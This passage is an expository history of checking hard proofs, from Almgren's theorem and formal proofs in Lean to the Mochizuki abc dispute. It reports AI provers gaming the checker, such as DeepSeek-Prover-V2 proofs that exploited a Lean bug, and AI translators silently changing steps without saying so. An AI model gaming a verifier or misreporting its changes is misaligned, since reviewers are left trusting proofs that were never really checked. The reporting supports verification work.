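Almgren treated such surfaces as graphs of functions that can take several values at a single point. He defined a quantity, the frequency, that measures how quickly the sheets come together. In the example it is 3/2 at every scale. He proved that for the multivalued functions that model these surfaces, the frequency never decreases as the region grows, so their sheets cannot come together infinitely fast.

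Another difficulty arises when the sheets bend together. The equation (w − z²)² = z⁵ gives the two sheets w = z² ± z^(5/2). When z is 0.0001, the shared bend z² is 100 times as large as the term that separates the sheets, so a magnified picture looks like one sheet counted twice. Subtracting z² makes the separation visible again. In general there is no formula to subtract, so Almgren had to construct a smooth surface, the centre manifold, that follows the average of the sheets closely enough to reveal their separation. This was one of the longest and hardest parts of the typescript.

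Camillo De Lellis and Emanuele Spadaro published a new version of the proof, a few hundred pages long, in a series of papers that ended in 2016. They kept Almgren's strategy but simplified the theory of multivalued functions and the construction of the centre manifold, using methods that analysts had developed since. The new proof established that the theorem is true and that the strategy works. It did not establish that every page of Almgren's typescript was correct, but mathematicians no longer needed to rely on the typescript for the theorem. Other researchers could also learn from the new papers, and by 2023 two groups had proved more detailed results about the shape of the singular set.

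The rewriting also supplied details missing from a proof that built on Almgren's work. In 1988 Sheldon Chang published a proof that two-dimensional area-minimising surfaces have only isolated singular points. The proof needed a modified centre manifold that can itself branch, but Chang only sketched how to adapt Almgren's construction. De Lellis, Spadaro and Luca Spolaor wrote out the full construction almost thirty years later.

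## Proofs checked by computer, and what still has to be trusted

De Lellis and Spadaro made Almgren's theorem readable by shortening the proof, but some proofs depend on calculations that nobody could do by hand. Mathematicians turned to formal proofs of the four colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture because human checking had not removed the doubt. Computer checking is now so reliable that the larger risk is usually misunderstanding what the checked theorem says.

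### Two proofs that referees could not finish

According to the four colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that countries sharing a border have different colours. Suppose some map needs five, and take one with as few countries as possible. No country on it can have only three neighbours, because you could then merge that country into a neighbour, colour the smaller map with four colours, and restore the country in a colour its neighbours don't use. Mathematicians call a pattern that can be ruled out like this reducible. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken listed nearly 2,000 patterns, argued that a smallest five-colour map must contain at least one of them, and used a computer to show that all of them are reducible.

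The part of Appel and Haken's proof that did not need a computer was also hard to check. It included hundreds of pages of diagrams, many of them on microfiche. Ulrich Schmidt checked about 40% of this part for a thesis in the early 1980s and found a significant mistake, which Appel and Haken repaired. In 1997 Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas published a simpler proof, which had 633 patterns and still needed a computer. They knew of nobody who had independently checked all of the original proof.

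In 2005, Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof of the four color theorem in the proof assistant Coq (now Rocq), following the 1997 version. He proved in Coq that his program for testing the patterns was correct, then ran the program inside Coq. Readers now had to trust only Coq's kernel, the small part of the software that checks that each step obeys the rules of logic, rather than a program written for this one theorem.

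According to the Kepler conjecture, equal balls can fill at most π/√18 of space, about 74%, the density of a greengrocer's stack of oranges. Hales announced a proof in 1998, with about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of programs and data. After four years, the referees said they were 99% certain it was correct but could not certify all the calculations. The *Annals of Mathematics* published the proof in 2005.

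By then Hales had begun a formal proof, which he and his colleagues completed in August 2014. Hales estimates that it took 20 work-years and 500,000 lines of code. The team used two proof assistants, HOL Light and Isabelle. The final theorem in HOL Light assumed one result proved in Isabelle, so people had to compare the two versions of that result themselves.

*Formally Verified Mathematics* (Avigad and Harrison, 2014) suggested that formal verification could become the new standard of rigour. Few mathematicians could have met that standard at 20 work-years per theorem.

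### How Lean checks a three-line theorem

This theorem says that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```
theorem even_add_even (m n a b : Nat) (hm : m = 2 * a) (hn : n = 2 * b) :
    m + n = 2 * (a + b) := by
  rw [hm, hn, Nat.mul_add]
```

The first two lines contain the statement. They introduce four natural numbers and two assumptions, named hm and hn, that m is twice a and n is twice b. The claim comes after the colon at the end of the first line.

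The third line is the proof script. The command "rw", short for "rewrite", replaces m with 2a, n with 2b, and 2(a + b) with 2a + 2b, using a theorem from Lean's library for the last step. Both sides are now identical, so the proof is finished. If you delete the last instruction, the two sides still look different and Lean reports an error.

Lean runs the script to build a much more detailed object called a proof term. In Lean's logic every object has a type. The type of the number 5 is Nat, and the type of a proof is the statement it proves. The kernel works out the type of the proof term and compares it with the theorem's statement. As *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) explains, the software that builds the term does not have to be trusted, because the kernel rejects a bad term whatever produced it.

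A proof may also use axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. Three are standard. The first treats two statements as equal if each implies the other. The second lets a proof choose an object from any nonempty collection. The third treats objects that a definition groups together as equal, so that 1/2 and 2/4 are the same fraction.

In Lean, the word "sorry" can stand in for a missing proof. overreacted's *The Math Is Haunted*, a beginner's introduction, uses it in place of a proof that 2 = 2. Lean lets the author continue but gives a warning, and the placeholder shows up as an extra axiom when someone checks which axioms the theorem depends on.

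### The Liquid Tensor Experiment

Computational Complexity (2026), reviewing Kevin Hartnett's history of Lean, contrasts Hales, who wanted to convince the world, with Peter Scholze, who wanted to convince himself. Scholze, a Fields medallist, and Dustin Clausen were building a framework for using algebraic methods on spaces from analysis, and it depended on a theorem about "liquid" vector spaces. Scholze had spent much of 2019 on the proof, "almost getting crazy over it", and still had "some small lingering doubts". He suspected that nobody else had checked the details, and in December 2020 he challenged users of proof assistants to formalise it.

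Johan Commelin led the team that formalized the proof in Lean. The hardest part was an estimate whose proof needed many constants, each chosen to suit the others. By June 2021 the project was half finished, and Antieau, who had heard Commelin lecture, noted that Scholze said the team had verified the main thing he was worried about. The rest took about another year, until July 2022, largely because Lean's library lacked much of the standard algebra the theorem needed.

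Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, says that the team made only minor corrections, and that it verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it. This was possible because the proof was divided into small, exact statements, and a contributor could prove one without knowing how the others fitted together.

Formalising the proof helped Scholze understand it better. The proof moves from the real numbers to a more complicated number system built from integers, and he had not known why this helped. To formalise the estimate, the team had to prove a lemma about convex shapes, which contain the straight line between any two of their points. Discussions during the formalisation then led Scholze to realise that the proof turns a problem about non-convex shapes over the real numbers into a convex problem over the integers.

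### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes how a team of agents running the company's model Claude produced a formal proof between 7 and 17 August 2026. People occasionally commented on priorities but wrote no mathematics and no Lean code apart from the one-line statement of the theorem. The 13 million lines of code contain 29,511 theorems and about 533,000 smaller lemmas.

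The agents followed the strategy of Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor. If aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ for a prime p of at least 5, then the curve y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ) would have very unusual properties. A theorem of Barry Mazur's rules out one way the argument could fail. Wiles and Taylor's work shows that the curve corresponds to a modular form, a highly symmetric function. Ken Ribet's theorem then implies that there is another modular form of a particularly simple kind, but no forms of that kind exist.

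Agents usually checked whether an intermediate statement was true before other agents worked on it, and they caught several false ones early. They also checked each other's estimates of difficulty. One agent expected a lemma to take a few days, but another noticed that the proof needed Ribet's theorem, which the project had estimated would take months. On the morning of the fifth day, the shared plan still set aside one to three weeks for the rest of Mazur's theorem, but the agents finished it that evening.

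Anthropic asked Kevin Buzzard, who leads a separate project to formalise the theorem, to look at the code. Buzzard writes on his blog, Xena, that he put the files in a sandbox, because code written by an AI could in principle delete everything on his computer, and ran out of memory when he tried to compile them. He told Anthropic that he could say nothing about the proof until he had seen it compile. The company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and he compiled the proof on that.

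The final statement needs only addition, powers and the natural numbers, so a reader can check it in a minute. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, used AI agents to compare some of the formal proof's intermediate results with the published papers. Many of the formal results cover only the special case that the proof needs, or use different definitions. Asher found no mathematical error in either version, but because of these differences, the formal proof does not certify the published papers line by line.

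### Buzzard's four questions

In November 2026 Buzzard set out four questions to ask before believing that a theorem is correct because Lean checked it, particularly if an AI wrote the code. The first is "Does the Lean statement match the informal statement?" His example is a version of Fermat's Last Theorem saying that, for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. This looks right but is false in Lean, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement.

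Anyone trying to prove that statement would soon discover the mistake, since no proof of it could pass. A statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous. Suppose an author accidentally required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3. No number satisfies both conditions, so the theorem would be easy to prove but would establish nothing. The formal proof about ζ(3) had a similar fault for years because of one missing equals sign.

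The amount of reading needed to check a statement varies widely. Buzzard describes a proposed Lean version of the Hodge conjecture that relies on more than 10,000 lines outside Mathlib; the classification of finite simple groups also relies on thousands. Readers need to check only the definitions that the final statement depends on. *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026) points out that intermediate facts may be pointless or mathematically meaningless without making the conclusion less valid.

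Hales recognised the importance of theorem statements early. In Quanta Magazine's *The Joy of Why* (2022), Buzzard recalls first hearing of Lean at a lecture where Hales proposed a database of theorem statements without proofs. People could check the statements in advance, instead of judging each new one when an AI system announces a proof.

Buzzard's second question is "does the code compile?" A file may fail to compile because the computer has too little memory, or because Lean changes so often that old files stop working. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes how the AI agents who write a website applied the four questions to the site's 26 Lean files. Two files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean, and the agents repaired both without changing any statement.

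The third question is whether the code proves the theorem as stated. A program can report success without a complete proof. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) identifies at least three claimed proofs by the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 that exploited a bug in an early version of Lean. One of Lean's automatic tools reported success without the usual warning about "sorry", but no theorem had gone through the kernel's ordinary check.

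The security company Trail of Bits found another example, described in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026). Lean has a function for extracting part of a piece of text. For an extremely distant position, the function's logical definition gave an empty result, while the compiled program returned the whole text. This mismatch was enough to "prove" that an empty text is not empty. Anything follows from a contradiction, so Lean displayed the tick marks of a finished proof next to Fermat's Last Theorem. The kernel was not at fault. The trick was visible in the proof's list of axioms, where a fourth entry showed that the proof relied on Lean's compiler.

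*Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, recommends a stricter tool called comparator for proofs that may be "malicious", including AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed. The user supplies the theorem's statement separately, and comparator checks that the submitted code proves exactly that statement using only the permitted axioms.

Buzzard's last question is "does the code exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?" AI agents ran six kernels on the 26 files on the Artificial Wasteland site, and all six accepted every file. But the agents also found thirteen places where the site's pages claimed more than the files proved. The kernels could not have found any of these mistakes. This evidence comes from only one site, and the reading was done by AI agents.

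### A false disproof accepted by two kernels

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an invalid Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture, written with help from an AI. The conjecture is that if you repeatedly halve a number when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you always reach 1. Both Lean's kernel and nanoda, an independent kernel written in another programming language, accepted the disproof.

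de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains how this happened. Lean lets users define new types of object, including types nested inside others, such as a tree whose branches form a list of smaller trees. To handle such a definition, the kernel builds a simplified helper type. If part of the definition had no effect on the objects being defined, it disappeared from the helper type, and the kernel never checked it. A meaningless expression hidden there could make the kernel accept a proof of a contradiction.

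Nanoda did check that part of the definition, but the version Kumar used had a different bug, and his proof hid an expression that this bug let through. Nanoda's maintainers had fixed their bug about a week before the Lean bug was reported. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence, but could not rule out that the AI had seen the report about nanoda. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the false proof to a short contradiction and reported it, and the Lean team had a fix within an hour.

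Lawrence Paulson, one of the developers of Isabelle, was not impressed by the second check. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he said he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. He prefers an older design in which the kernel makes theorems directly and does not need to store huge proof terms. He also acknowledged that people have found similar bugs in Isabelle.

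Independent checkers soon did better. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI specialised in security to search Lean's kernel for more mistakes, and de Moura reported on 1 August that nanoda caught all those found by then. A later search found three more. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), nanoda rejected the proofs that exploited one of them but accepted a false proof based on another. The third depended on how Lean manages memory, so it did not affect kernels that did not use Lean's runtime. These results show that a second kernel can catch real faults, but because Selsam was looking for bugs, they do not show how often it would do so with ordinary proofs.

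Kernels written by different people can still have the same mistakes, just as the three teams who wrote out Perelman's proof could all have repeated an error from the same notes. In the Collatz case, a third kernel, lean4lean, had the same fault as the official one because its author had copied that part of the design.

de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, announced in October that Lean would include four additional kernels. One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that it never accepts a contradiction, as long as a certain version of set theory is consistent. The official kernel checked that proof, so the argument is slightly circular. A fault in the official kernel could in principle have let through a bad proof about con-leche, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if con-leche then accepted the same false theorems.

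These bugs mattered little when people wrote formal proofs themselves, because exploiting them takes unusual code that an honest author would almost never write by accident. But an AI system that is rewarded whenever Lean accepts its proof may be rewarded for writing such code. The largest AI proofs are also the hardest to recheck, and de Moura says that current methods for running external kernels do not scale to libraries of many millions of lines.

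Anthropic reports that both comparator and nanoda accepted its Fermat proof in August. Those checks came before the September release of Lean that fixed Selsam's three later bugs, so they are worth repeating with current versions. There is no sign that the proof uses any of these bugs.

### How reliable Hales thinks Lean is

Hales, who wrote in October 2026 that he values mathematics for its consistency and its "unparalleled reliability", was reassuring about Lean's logic. Benjamin Werner had shown in 1997 that a logic close to Lean's can be translated into ordinary set theory, and back, if the set theory also includes some very large sets, which are closely related to Grothendieck's universes. Bresolin and Mamino's *Reflections on Trusting Lean* shows more precisely that the statements Lean can prove about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers are exactly those that follow from the usual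 axioms together with infinitely many of these large sets. A contradiction in Lean's logic would therefore mean a contradiction in a version of set theory that specialists have studied for decades.

The software can be faulty even when the logic is sound, as the Collatz episode showed. Huxiu's *陶哲轩在“害怕”什么？* (2026), a Chinese news report on Hales's essay, says that Hales and Terence Tao are mainly concerned about AI systems both producing and checking proofs on a large scale. People might then be unable to tell why a theorem holds or whether to trust the process. More kernels would help people decide whether to trust the process, but wouldn't help them understand why a theorem holds.

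### When the explanation differs from the checked proof

AI companies often publish a readable paper alongside the Lean code, but the code may not confirm the paper, as Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*. An AI translating a written proof into Lean succeeds as soon as Lean accepts the result, so it can repair or replace a bad step without reporting the change. They examined OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the written one.

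Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving ambiguities in mathematical writing is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. That result covers every possible text, including extremely contrived ones, so the mistranslations they found are better evidence about ordinary papers. If a Lean-checked theorem is stated correctly in Lean, it is true even when the accompanying paper is wrong. But people who want to know why it is true will read the paper, which perhaps nobody has checked.

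A formal proof can help with understanding if somebody studies it, but the kernel can check it without anyone identifying the argument it uses. During the Fermat run, a human reviewer remarked that the agents' proof of Mazur's theorem did not follow the usual route. About five hours after finishing that part, a Claude agent went back through the statements and worked out that the proof used an argument from Mazur's 1977 paper instead of the better-known one from 1978.

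## Inter-universal Teichmüller theory: fourteen years without agreement

Peter Scholze could hand his theorem on liquid vector spaces to a team of Lean users because he could say exactly what each step was supposed to prove. In 2024 two leaders of that team, Johan Commelin and Adam Topaz, began working in earnest on Shinichi Mochizuki's 2012 proof of the abc conjecture. They are stuck at one step, where most number theorists with an opinion think the proof fails. Mochizuki and his colleagues in Kyoto consider it correct and complete, and neither side has persuaded the other.

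### The abc conjecture

Let a and b be positive whole numbers with no common factor, let c be their sum, and let d be the product of the distinct primes that divide a, b or c. For 5 + 16 = 21, these primes are 2, 3, 5 and 7, so d is 210, ten times as large as c. In most such sums d is larger than c, but 3 + 125 = 128 is an exception. Since 125 is 5³ and 128 is 2⁷, the only primes are 2, 3 and 5, so d is 30 and c is more than four times as large.

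*The ABC Conjecture has not been proved* (O'Neil, 2012) states the conjecture as follows: for every ε > 0, only finitely many such sums have c > d^(1+ε). Since 128 is about 30^1.427, the sum 3 + 125 = 128 is an exception for ε = 0.4 but not for ε = 0.5. Without the ε, the conjecture would be false, because infinitely many sums have c > d. For example, in 1 + (9ⁿ − 1) = 9ⁿ, the middle number is always divisible by 8, and the repeated factors of 2 keep d below three-quarters of c for every n.

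Many theorems about whole numbers would follow from the conjecture or from slightly stronger versions of it. For example, no known sum has c greater than d². In a solution of xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ without common factors, d is at most xyz, which is less than z³. If c is never greater than d², then zⁿ is less than z⁶, so n is at most 5. Mathematicians had ruled out solutions for exponents 3, 4 and 5 by 1825.

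### The papers of August 2012

Mochizuki, who works at the Research Institute for Mathematical Sciences (RIMS) in Kyoto, had already proved one of Grothendieck's conjectures in anabelian geometry when he posted four papers in August 2012 on what he calls inter-universal Teichmüller theory (IUT). The last paper presents the abc conjecture as a consequence of the theory. The four papers fill about 700 journal pages and use a vocabulary he had largely invented, for objects such as Frobenioids and Hodge theaters. *On the Formalization of IUT* (Mochizuki, 2026) lists 17 earlier papers, published over two decades, whose results the theory uses.

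In 2015 many arithmetic geometers who were new to the theory met in Oxford to try to understand it. Kiran Kedlaya, who took part, recalls in ZEN University's *For the LANA Project Announcement* (2026) that they read and presented Mochizuki's earlier papers. He found the week enlightening, but it did not lead to a breakthrough.

Progress has been slow partly because the rewards come very late. Someone learning Grothendieck's geometry could use it on familiar problems long before mastering the whole, while a reader of IUT has to reach the end of the third paper before learning anything new about ordinary numbers. Mochizuki describes a vicious cycle. People won't study the papers seriously until they have some confidence that the theory is correct, for example from a clear summary of the argument, but he thinks they can understand the logic only by studying the papers in detail. When he tells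 them the logic is simple, they feel insulted or refuse to believe that so much could follow from it.

### The inequality in dispute

Mochizuki attaches to each sum the curve y² = x(x − a)(x + b), the kind of curve that also appears in the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Like the number systems in Heegner's proof, each curve has a number j. For 3 + 125 = 128 it is

16009³/(2⁶ × 3² × 5⁶)

The denominator is 9,000,000 and depends on how many times each prime divides a, b and c. Its logarithm, about 16.0, is called log(q). When a and b are similar in size, log(q) is roughly six times log c, and earlier work by Mochizuki reduces the conjecture to such cases. So it is enough to show that log(q) can't be much more than six times log d.

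To do this, Mochizuki chooses a prime l and uses the squares 1, 4, 9, … up to ((l − 1)/2)². Their average, N, is l(l + 1)/12. For l = 11 the squares are 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25, and N is 11. Write Q for log(q)/(2l), and let V be the logarithm of the volume of a certain region. The proof needs two inequalities:

−Q ≤ V

V ≤ −NQ + E

Here E is an error term that counts most primes about once, however often they divide a, b or c. Together the inequalities give (N − 1)Q ≤ E, so Q cannot be large. *The inter-universal Teichmüller theory and new Diophantine results over the rational numbers* (2025) writes out the resulting bound on log(q):

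(1/6) log(q) ≤ (l² + 5l)/(l² + l − 12) × S

S is mainly a sum of logarithms of the primes involved. The fraction in front is 1.47 for l = 11 and 1.04 for l = 101. A larger l therefore brings the bound closer to what the conjecture requires, but also makes S larger.

Critics have mostly not challenged the long calculation that gives the upper bound on V. The dispute centres on the lower bound, −Q ≤ V, which is Corollary 3.12 of the third paper.

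Mochizuki derives it from Theorem 3.11, which takes up eight pages. He starts with two copies of the same number system and joins them by a link that matches q in one copy with the powers q, q⁴, q⁹ and so on in the other. His simplified model of this link is the map that raises every number to a fixed power. Joining the two copies by squaring, for instance, preserves multiplication, because (2 × 3)² = 2² × 3², but not addition, because (1 + 2)² is 9 while 1² + 2² is 5.

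Theorem 3.11 describes an algorithm that uses only what the two copies share. The algorithm produces a region that contains the powers of q and makes sense from either side, though with some blurring. V measures the size of this region. To get Corollary 3.12, Mochizuki argues that the algorithm could have produced q itself. If so, the region's volume must be at least that of q, which gives −Q ≤ V.

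Everything depends on that last identification. Without it, the calculation still shows that V is small, but no contradiction arises when Q is large.

### Scholze and Stix in Kyoto

In March 2018 Scholze and Jakob Stix spent a week in Kyoto discussing the proof with Mochizuki and his colleague Yuichiro Hoshi. According to Mochizuki's *Report on the Current Situation Surrounding Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory (IUT)* (2025), Scholze and Stix did not contest Theorem 3.11 but said they could not see how to get any non-trivial result about numbers out of the theory.

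In their manuscript about the visit, Scholze and Stix strip away most of the machinery and keep several copies of the real numbers, one for each place where the proof measures a volume. Comparing volumes requires converting from one copy to another, and these conversions can be inconsistent, just as they can between three rulers with different scales. If a length of 1 is converted from the first ruler to the second, then to the third and back to the first, and it becomes 4, the conversion rules are inconsistent. Scholze and Stix found loops of this kind in the proof, with factors equal to the squares 1, 4, 9 and so on.

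You can repair the conversions by inserting a factor that grows like l². But N also grows like l², and the proof works only because N is much bigger than 1. After the repair, the two inequalities amount to something like −NQ ≤ −NQ + E, which implies only that E is not negative and puts no limit on Q. Scholze and Stix concluded that the proof did not work, and they were confident that restoring the details they had left out would not change this.

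### Mochizuki's reply

Mochizuki replies that Scholze and Stix refuted a theory of their own rather than his. He says they never stated precisely, let alone proved, how their simplified version is related to his papers. He also complains that no journal has published their manuscript and that they have declined his offers of further discussion.

His 2025 report illustrates the point with an example. If we treat the natural numbers 2 and 3 as the same, then 1 + 2 = 3 becomes 1 + 3 = 3. This contradiction is not evidence against addition, because it comes entirely from removing the distinction between 2 and 3. In Mochizuki's view, Scholze and Stix got their contradiction in the same way, by removing labels that keep different copies apart.

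The example proves that a careless identification can produce a contradiction in a sound theory, but it is less convincing as an answer to Scholze and Stix. Nobody would expect to merge the numbers 2 and 3, because they have different properties, but two copies of the real numbers have the same properties, and mathematicians routinely treat such copies as interchangeable. In *Two Number Theory Items (and Woody Allen)*, a 2025 discussion on the blog of the mathematical physicist Peter Woit, David Roberts compares Mochizuki's concern to worrying that two people must label their copies of the complex numbers with their own names. For the reply to work, Mochizuki would need to say what information is lost when the copies are identified and show exactly where his proof uses it.

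James Douglas Boyd, who had spent about two years in discussions with Mochizuki, came to agree with the critics. In the same thread, he compares the theory to an expression whose left and right sides run on separate computers. The expression has a syntax error, but the error appears only when both sides run on the same computer.

Mochizuki is more convincing when he says that the failure of one way to get an inequality does not rule out another. Scholze and Stix examined a simplified version of the argument, so they could show at most that the proof fails if their simplification keeps everything that matters. Scholze went further in 2020, writing that "there is just no way that anything like what Mochizuki does can work".

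### Publication and later use

*Publications of RIMS*, the journal of Mochizuki's institute, published the four papers in 2021. Mochizuki was its chief editor, though the journal said he had taken no part in handling them. He now points out that the five papers that make up IUT passed peer review and appeared in two international journals, and says that mathematicians have verified the theory "countless times".

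Publication was much weaker evidence of correctness than usual, because two well-known specialists had already publicly objected to a particular step and the published version did not satisfy them. The referees' names and reports are not public, so nobody outside the journal can see how the referees dealt with the objection.

People have also applied the theory, but these applications do not test it as applications tested Grothendieck's. The 2025 paper on new Diophantine results derives its main inequality from a version of Corollary 3.12, which it proves in one sentence by citing Mochizuki. If the corollary is unproved, so are the new results. Checking them numerically would not help much either, because most number theorists expect the abc conjecture to be true and would be surprised by a counterexample to bounds of this kind.

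### Joshi's attempt to repair the proof

In a 2025 report quoted in the discussion on Woit's blog, Kirti Joshi of the University of Arizona says that every assertion in the Scholze–Stix manuscript is false and that Mochizuki's proof is incomplete. The theory needs distinct versions of the same arithmetic, which Mochizuki calls arithmetic holomorphic structures. Joshi argues that Mochizuki's definition is too weak to establish that two distinct structures exist. He says Scholze and Stix noticed this problem but wrongly concluded that there could not be many such structures.

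Joshi himself builds such structures by other means. In *Construction of Arithmetic Teichmuller Spaces III* (2024), he offers a proof of Corollary 3.12 and says that, given his results, one could also proceed exactly as Mochizuki does. Two months later he announced a proof of the abc conjecture in *Construction of Arithmetic Teichmuller Spaces IV* (2024). To prove several of the volume calculations in that paper, he simply cites numbered steps in Mochizuki's fourth paper. His proof is therefore only partly independent of Mochizuki's, but people do not dispute the part he borrows.

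Neither camp has accepted Joshi's work. Scholze disagrees with it, and Mochizuki says Joshi has no publications in the two fields that matter most for it. Woit reported in 2025 that every expert he had asked was pessimistic. He saw no point in non-experts debating the proof until someone other than Joshi had gone through it and become convinced, and could explain it to others.

### Project LANA

The most thorough outside examination has come from Project LANA, short for "Lean for ANAbelian geometry". Fumiharu Kato, who directs the mathematics centre at ZEN University in Japan, began preparing it in autumn 2023 and kept it secret until 31 March 2026. The core members are Kato, Commelin, Topaz, Kedlaya and Hoshi, and about seven students and younger researchers work with them. They want to formalise anabelian geometry in Lean and find out whether IUT can be formalised too.

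After the Liquid Tensor Experiment, people had asked Commelin whether Lean should be used on Mochizuki's theory. He replied that it should, but only if experts in the theory took part. Hoshi filled that role and spent more than a year explaining the papers to the others. The group met for intensive sessions in Japan, Canada, the Netherlands and the United States. Their work resembles the Leningrad seminar's work with de Branges, except that it took far longer and a close colleague stood in for the author for much of it.

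In March 2026 Hoshi said that many members still felt there was "some insurmountable wall" between Theorem 3.11 and Corollary 3.12, and he blamed his own shortcomings as a teacher. Topaz said the team had tried several approaches to this point and could now describe it precisely enough to write it in Lean, but could not get past it.

The team published an interim report on 17 July. According to ZEN University's summary, *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026), many members find two things unclear. Mochizuki's papers treat two calculations of the volume that belongs to q as "tautologically equivalent" without clearly explaining why. The papers also do not explain how to identify one of the algorithm's several possible outputs with the input data, which Corollary 3.12 requires to get from the region to q.

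The team's interim report reduces the problem to a single statement, a compatibility numbered (9-1), on which the final inequality depends. The team writes that (9-1) is "not manifestly false" but that they have no proof of it. Passages from the report appear in a reader's comment on Woit's post *Various and Sundry* (2026).

LANA also disagrees with Scholze and Stix about what their argument shows. The team accepts that the conversions in the Scholze–Stix diagram are inconsistent, and that repairing them would require a factor too large for the abc conjecture to follow. But it does not think Mochizuki's proof has to use that diagram. On its reading, he compares two quantities on the same side of the link between the two copies, rather than volumes on opposite sides, so the inconsistency is not by itself a defect in his strategy. Kedlaya had reached a similar view before joining the team,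 and attributed the apparent contradiction to a miscommunication.

The project has therefore suspended judgement on whether IUT proves the abc conjecture. Kato says the team cannot yet tell whether it has found a mathematical gap or a limit in its own understanding, and it is still talking with Mochizuki.

This caution makes sense for a project that needs Mochizuki's cooperation, but the evidence leans towards a gap in the proof. LANA's members had good reasons to hope for a positive answer. One core member is among the theory's leading experts, Kato had written a popular book about it, and Kedlaya had promised to spend "social capital" on persuading other number theorists if the proof held up. They worked on a few pages of text for well over a year and did not find an adequate argument for the step.

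### A gap or a wall

Woit thought the July report confirmed what Scholze and Stix had said eight years earlier. In his view, LANA had found a precise gap, which it called a "wall", in the same place, and the journal had published an incomplete proof.

A commenter, Wolfgang Keller, objected, quoting the passages in which LANA explains why the Scholze–Stix argument does not show a defect in Mochizuki's strategy. Woit replied that Scholze and Stix had identified the step for which Mochizuki could give no convincing argument, and had separately explained why their best reconstruction of it could not work. He said they had not claimed to prove that the gap could not be fixed. He described this as a non-expert's opinion and said he had stopped consulting specialists because they had told him long ago that they considered the subject a waste of time.

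Woit seems right about where the problem lies, since both groups stopped between Theorem 3.11 and Corollary 3.12. Keller is right that they reached different conclusions there. If LANA's analysis is sound, Scholze's remark that nothing of this kind can work was too strong, because it would also have to rule out (9-1). But the argument has a gap as long as (9-1) is unproved, whether or not it is true.

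LANA made this progress before formalising the disputed part of the theory. Preparing that part for Lean exposed a statement that the proof needs but the papers do not prove. Similar preparation exposed the hole in Fukui's magic-square manuscript. Each side of the dispute says the other has misunderstood, so a numbered statement that everyone can try to prove or disprove is more useful than another general assessment.

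### Lean code from Kyoto

Mochizuki has become enthusiastic about Lean too, but for a different purpose. He wants a machine-checked record of IUT's logic so that he can explain it to people without their misreading it. He wrote in April 2026 that verifying the theory was not his main interest, because its logic is "rather simple".

His group plans to formalise the theory in five stages and is early in the first, which covers the step from Theorem 3.11 to Corollary 3.12. It has divided this step into several parts by adding an intermediate result, "3.11.5", that is not in the original papers. The group has written skeleton code for the last part, from 3.11.5 to the corollary, and is working on the earlier parts. Mochizuki says the skeleton records the logic of the final portion in a "nonnegatable fashion", but that it needs more detail before he can release it.

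Until he does, other people cannot tell what the code assumes. A skeleton can show that the corollary follows from certain hypotheses, but if one of these is equivalent to LANA's compatibility, Lean will accept the code even if nobody has proved the disputed step. Mochizuki also reports that the code overcame the vicious cycle with a group of mathematicians who knew Lean well but IUT only superficially. This group sounds like LANA, but LANA said in July that it still had no proof.

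Boyd doubted that Lean could resolve the dispute, because each side could write code that kept the copies separate or identified them, as it preferred. Timothy Chow answered on Woit's blog that this would not matter if the code proved the abc conjecture. The conjecture is about only whole numbers and primes, so once Lean had verified a proof of it, nobody would need to agree on how to label the copies in it.

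Chow also explained why a failure to formalise the proof would be inconclusive. Lean can confirm a proof or a disproof of the abc conjecture, but it cannot show that a particular text lacks the ideas for a proof. An author can always say that the people writing the code were not good enough. Chow thought that a well-funded attempt that failed might eventually persuade the public anyway.

### Alpöge's announcement

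A separate proof of the abc conjecture may appear before the dispute ends. Anadolu Ajansı's *Anthropic araştırmacısı, yapay zekayla matematiğin önemli problemlerini çözdüğünü öne sürdü* reported on 8 December 2026 that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had announced a proof of the conjecture. Alpöge worked with an unnamed colleague and made heavy use of the company's model Claude. He also announced results associated with Roth, Mordell and Vojta, who studied related questions about how closely fractions can approximate numbers and how many solutions equations have.

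Alpöge released 41 Lean files that state these results without proofs, which he said would follow soon. At the time of the report, Lean could therefore check only whether the statements make sense. Publishing them early lets people check the statements before the proofs arrive, along the lines Hales had proposed. Alpöge had also announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, and Lean accepted that proof. His record is a good reason to expect the new proofs to be correct, much as Ramanujan's was a good reason to trust a new continued fraction from him, but the proofs are still needed.

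If Lean accepts the proof, the abc conjecture will be established, but Mochizuki's argument will still lack an accepted derivation of Corollary 3.12. Baker's proof did little to vindicate Heegner's, and a new proof of abc would support IUT only if it passed through something like (9-1) or gave other people a way to prove Mochizuki's inequality. A new proof would also mean that no one could refute Mochizuki's by disproving its conclusion.

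### What the other proofs had

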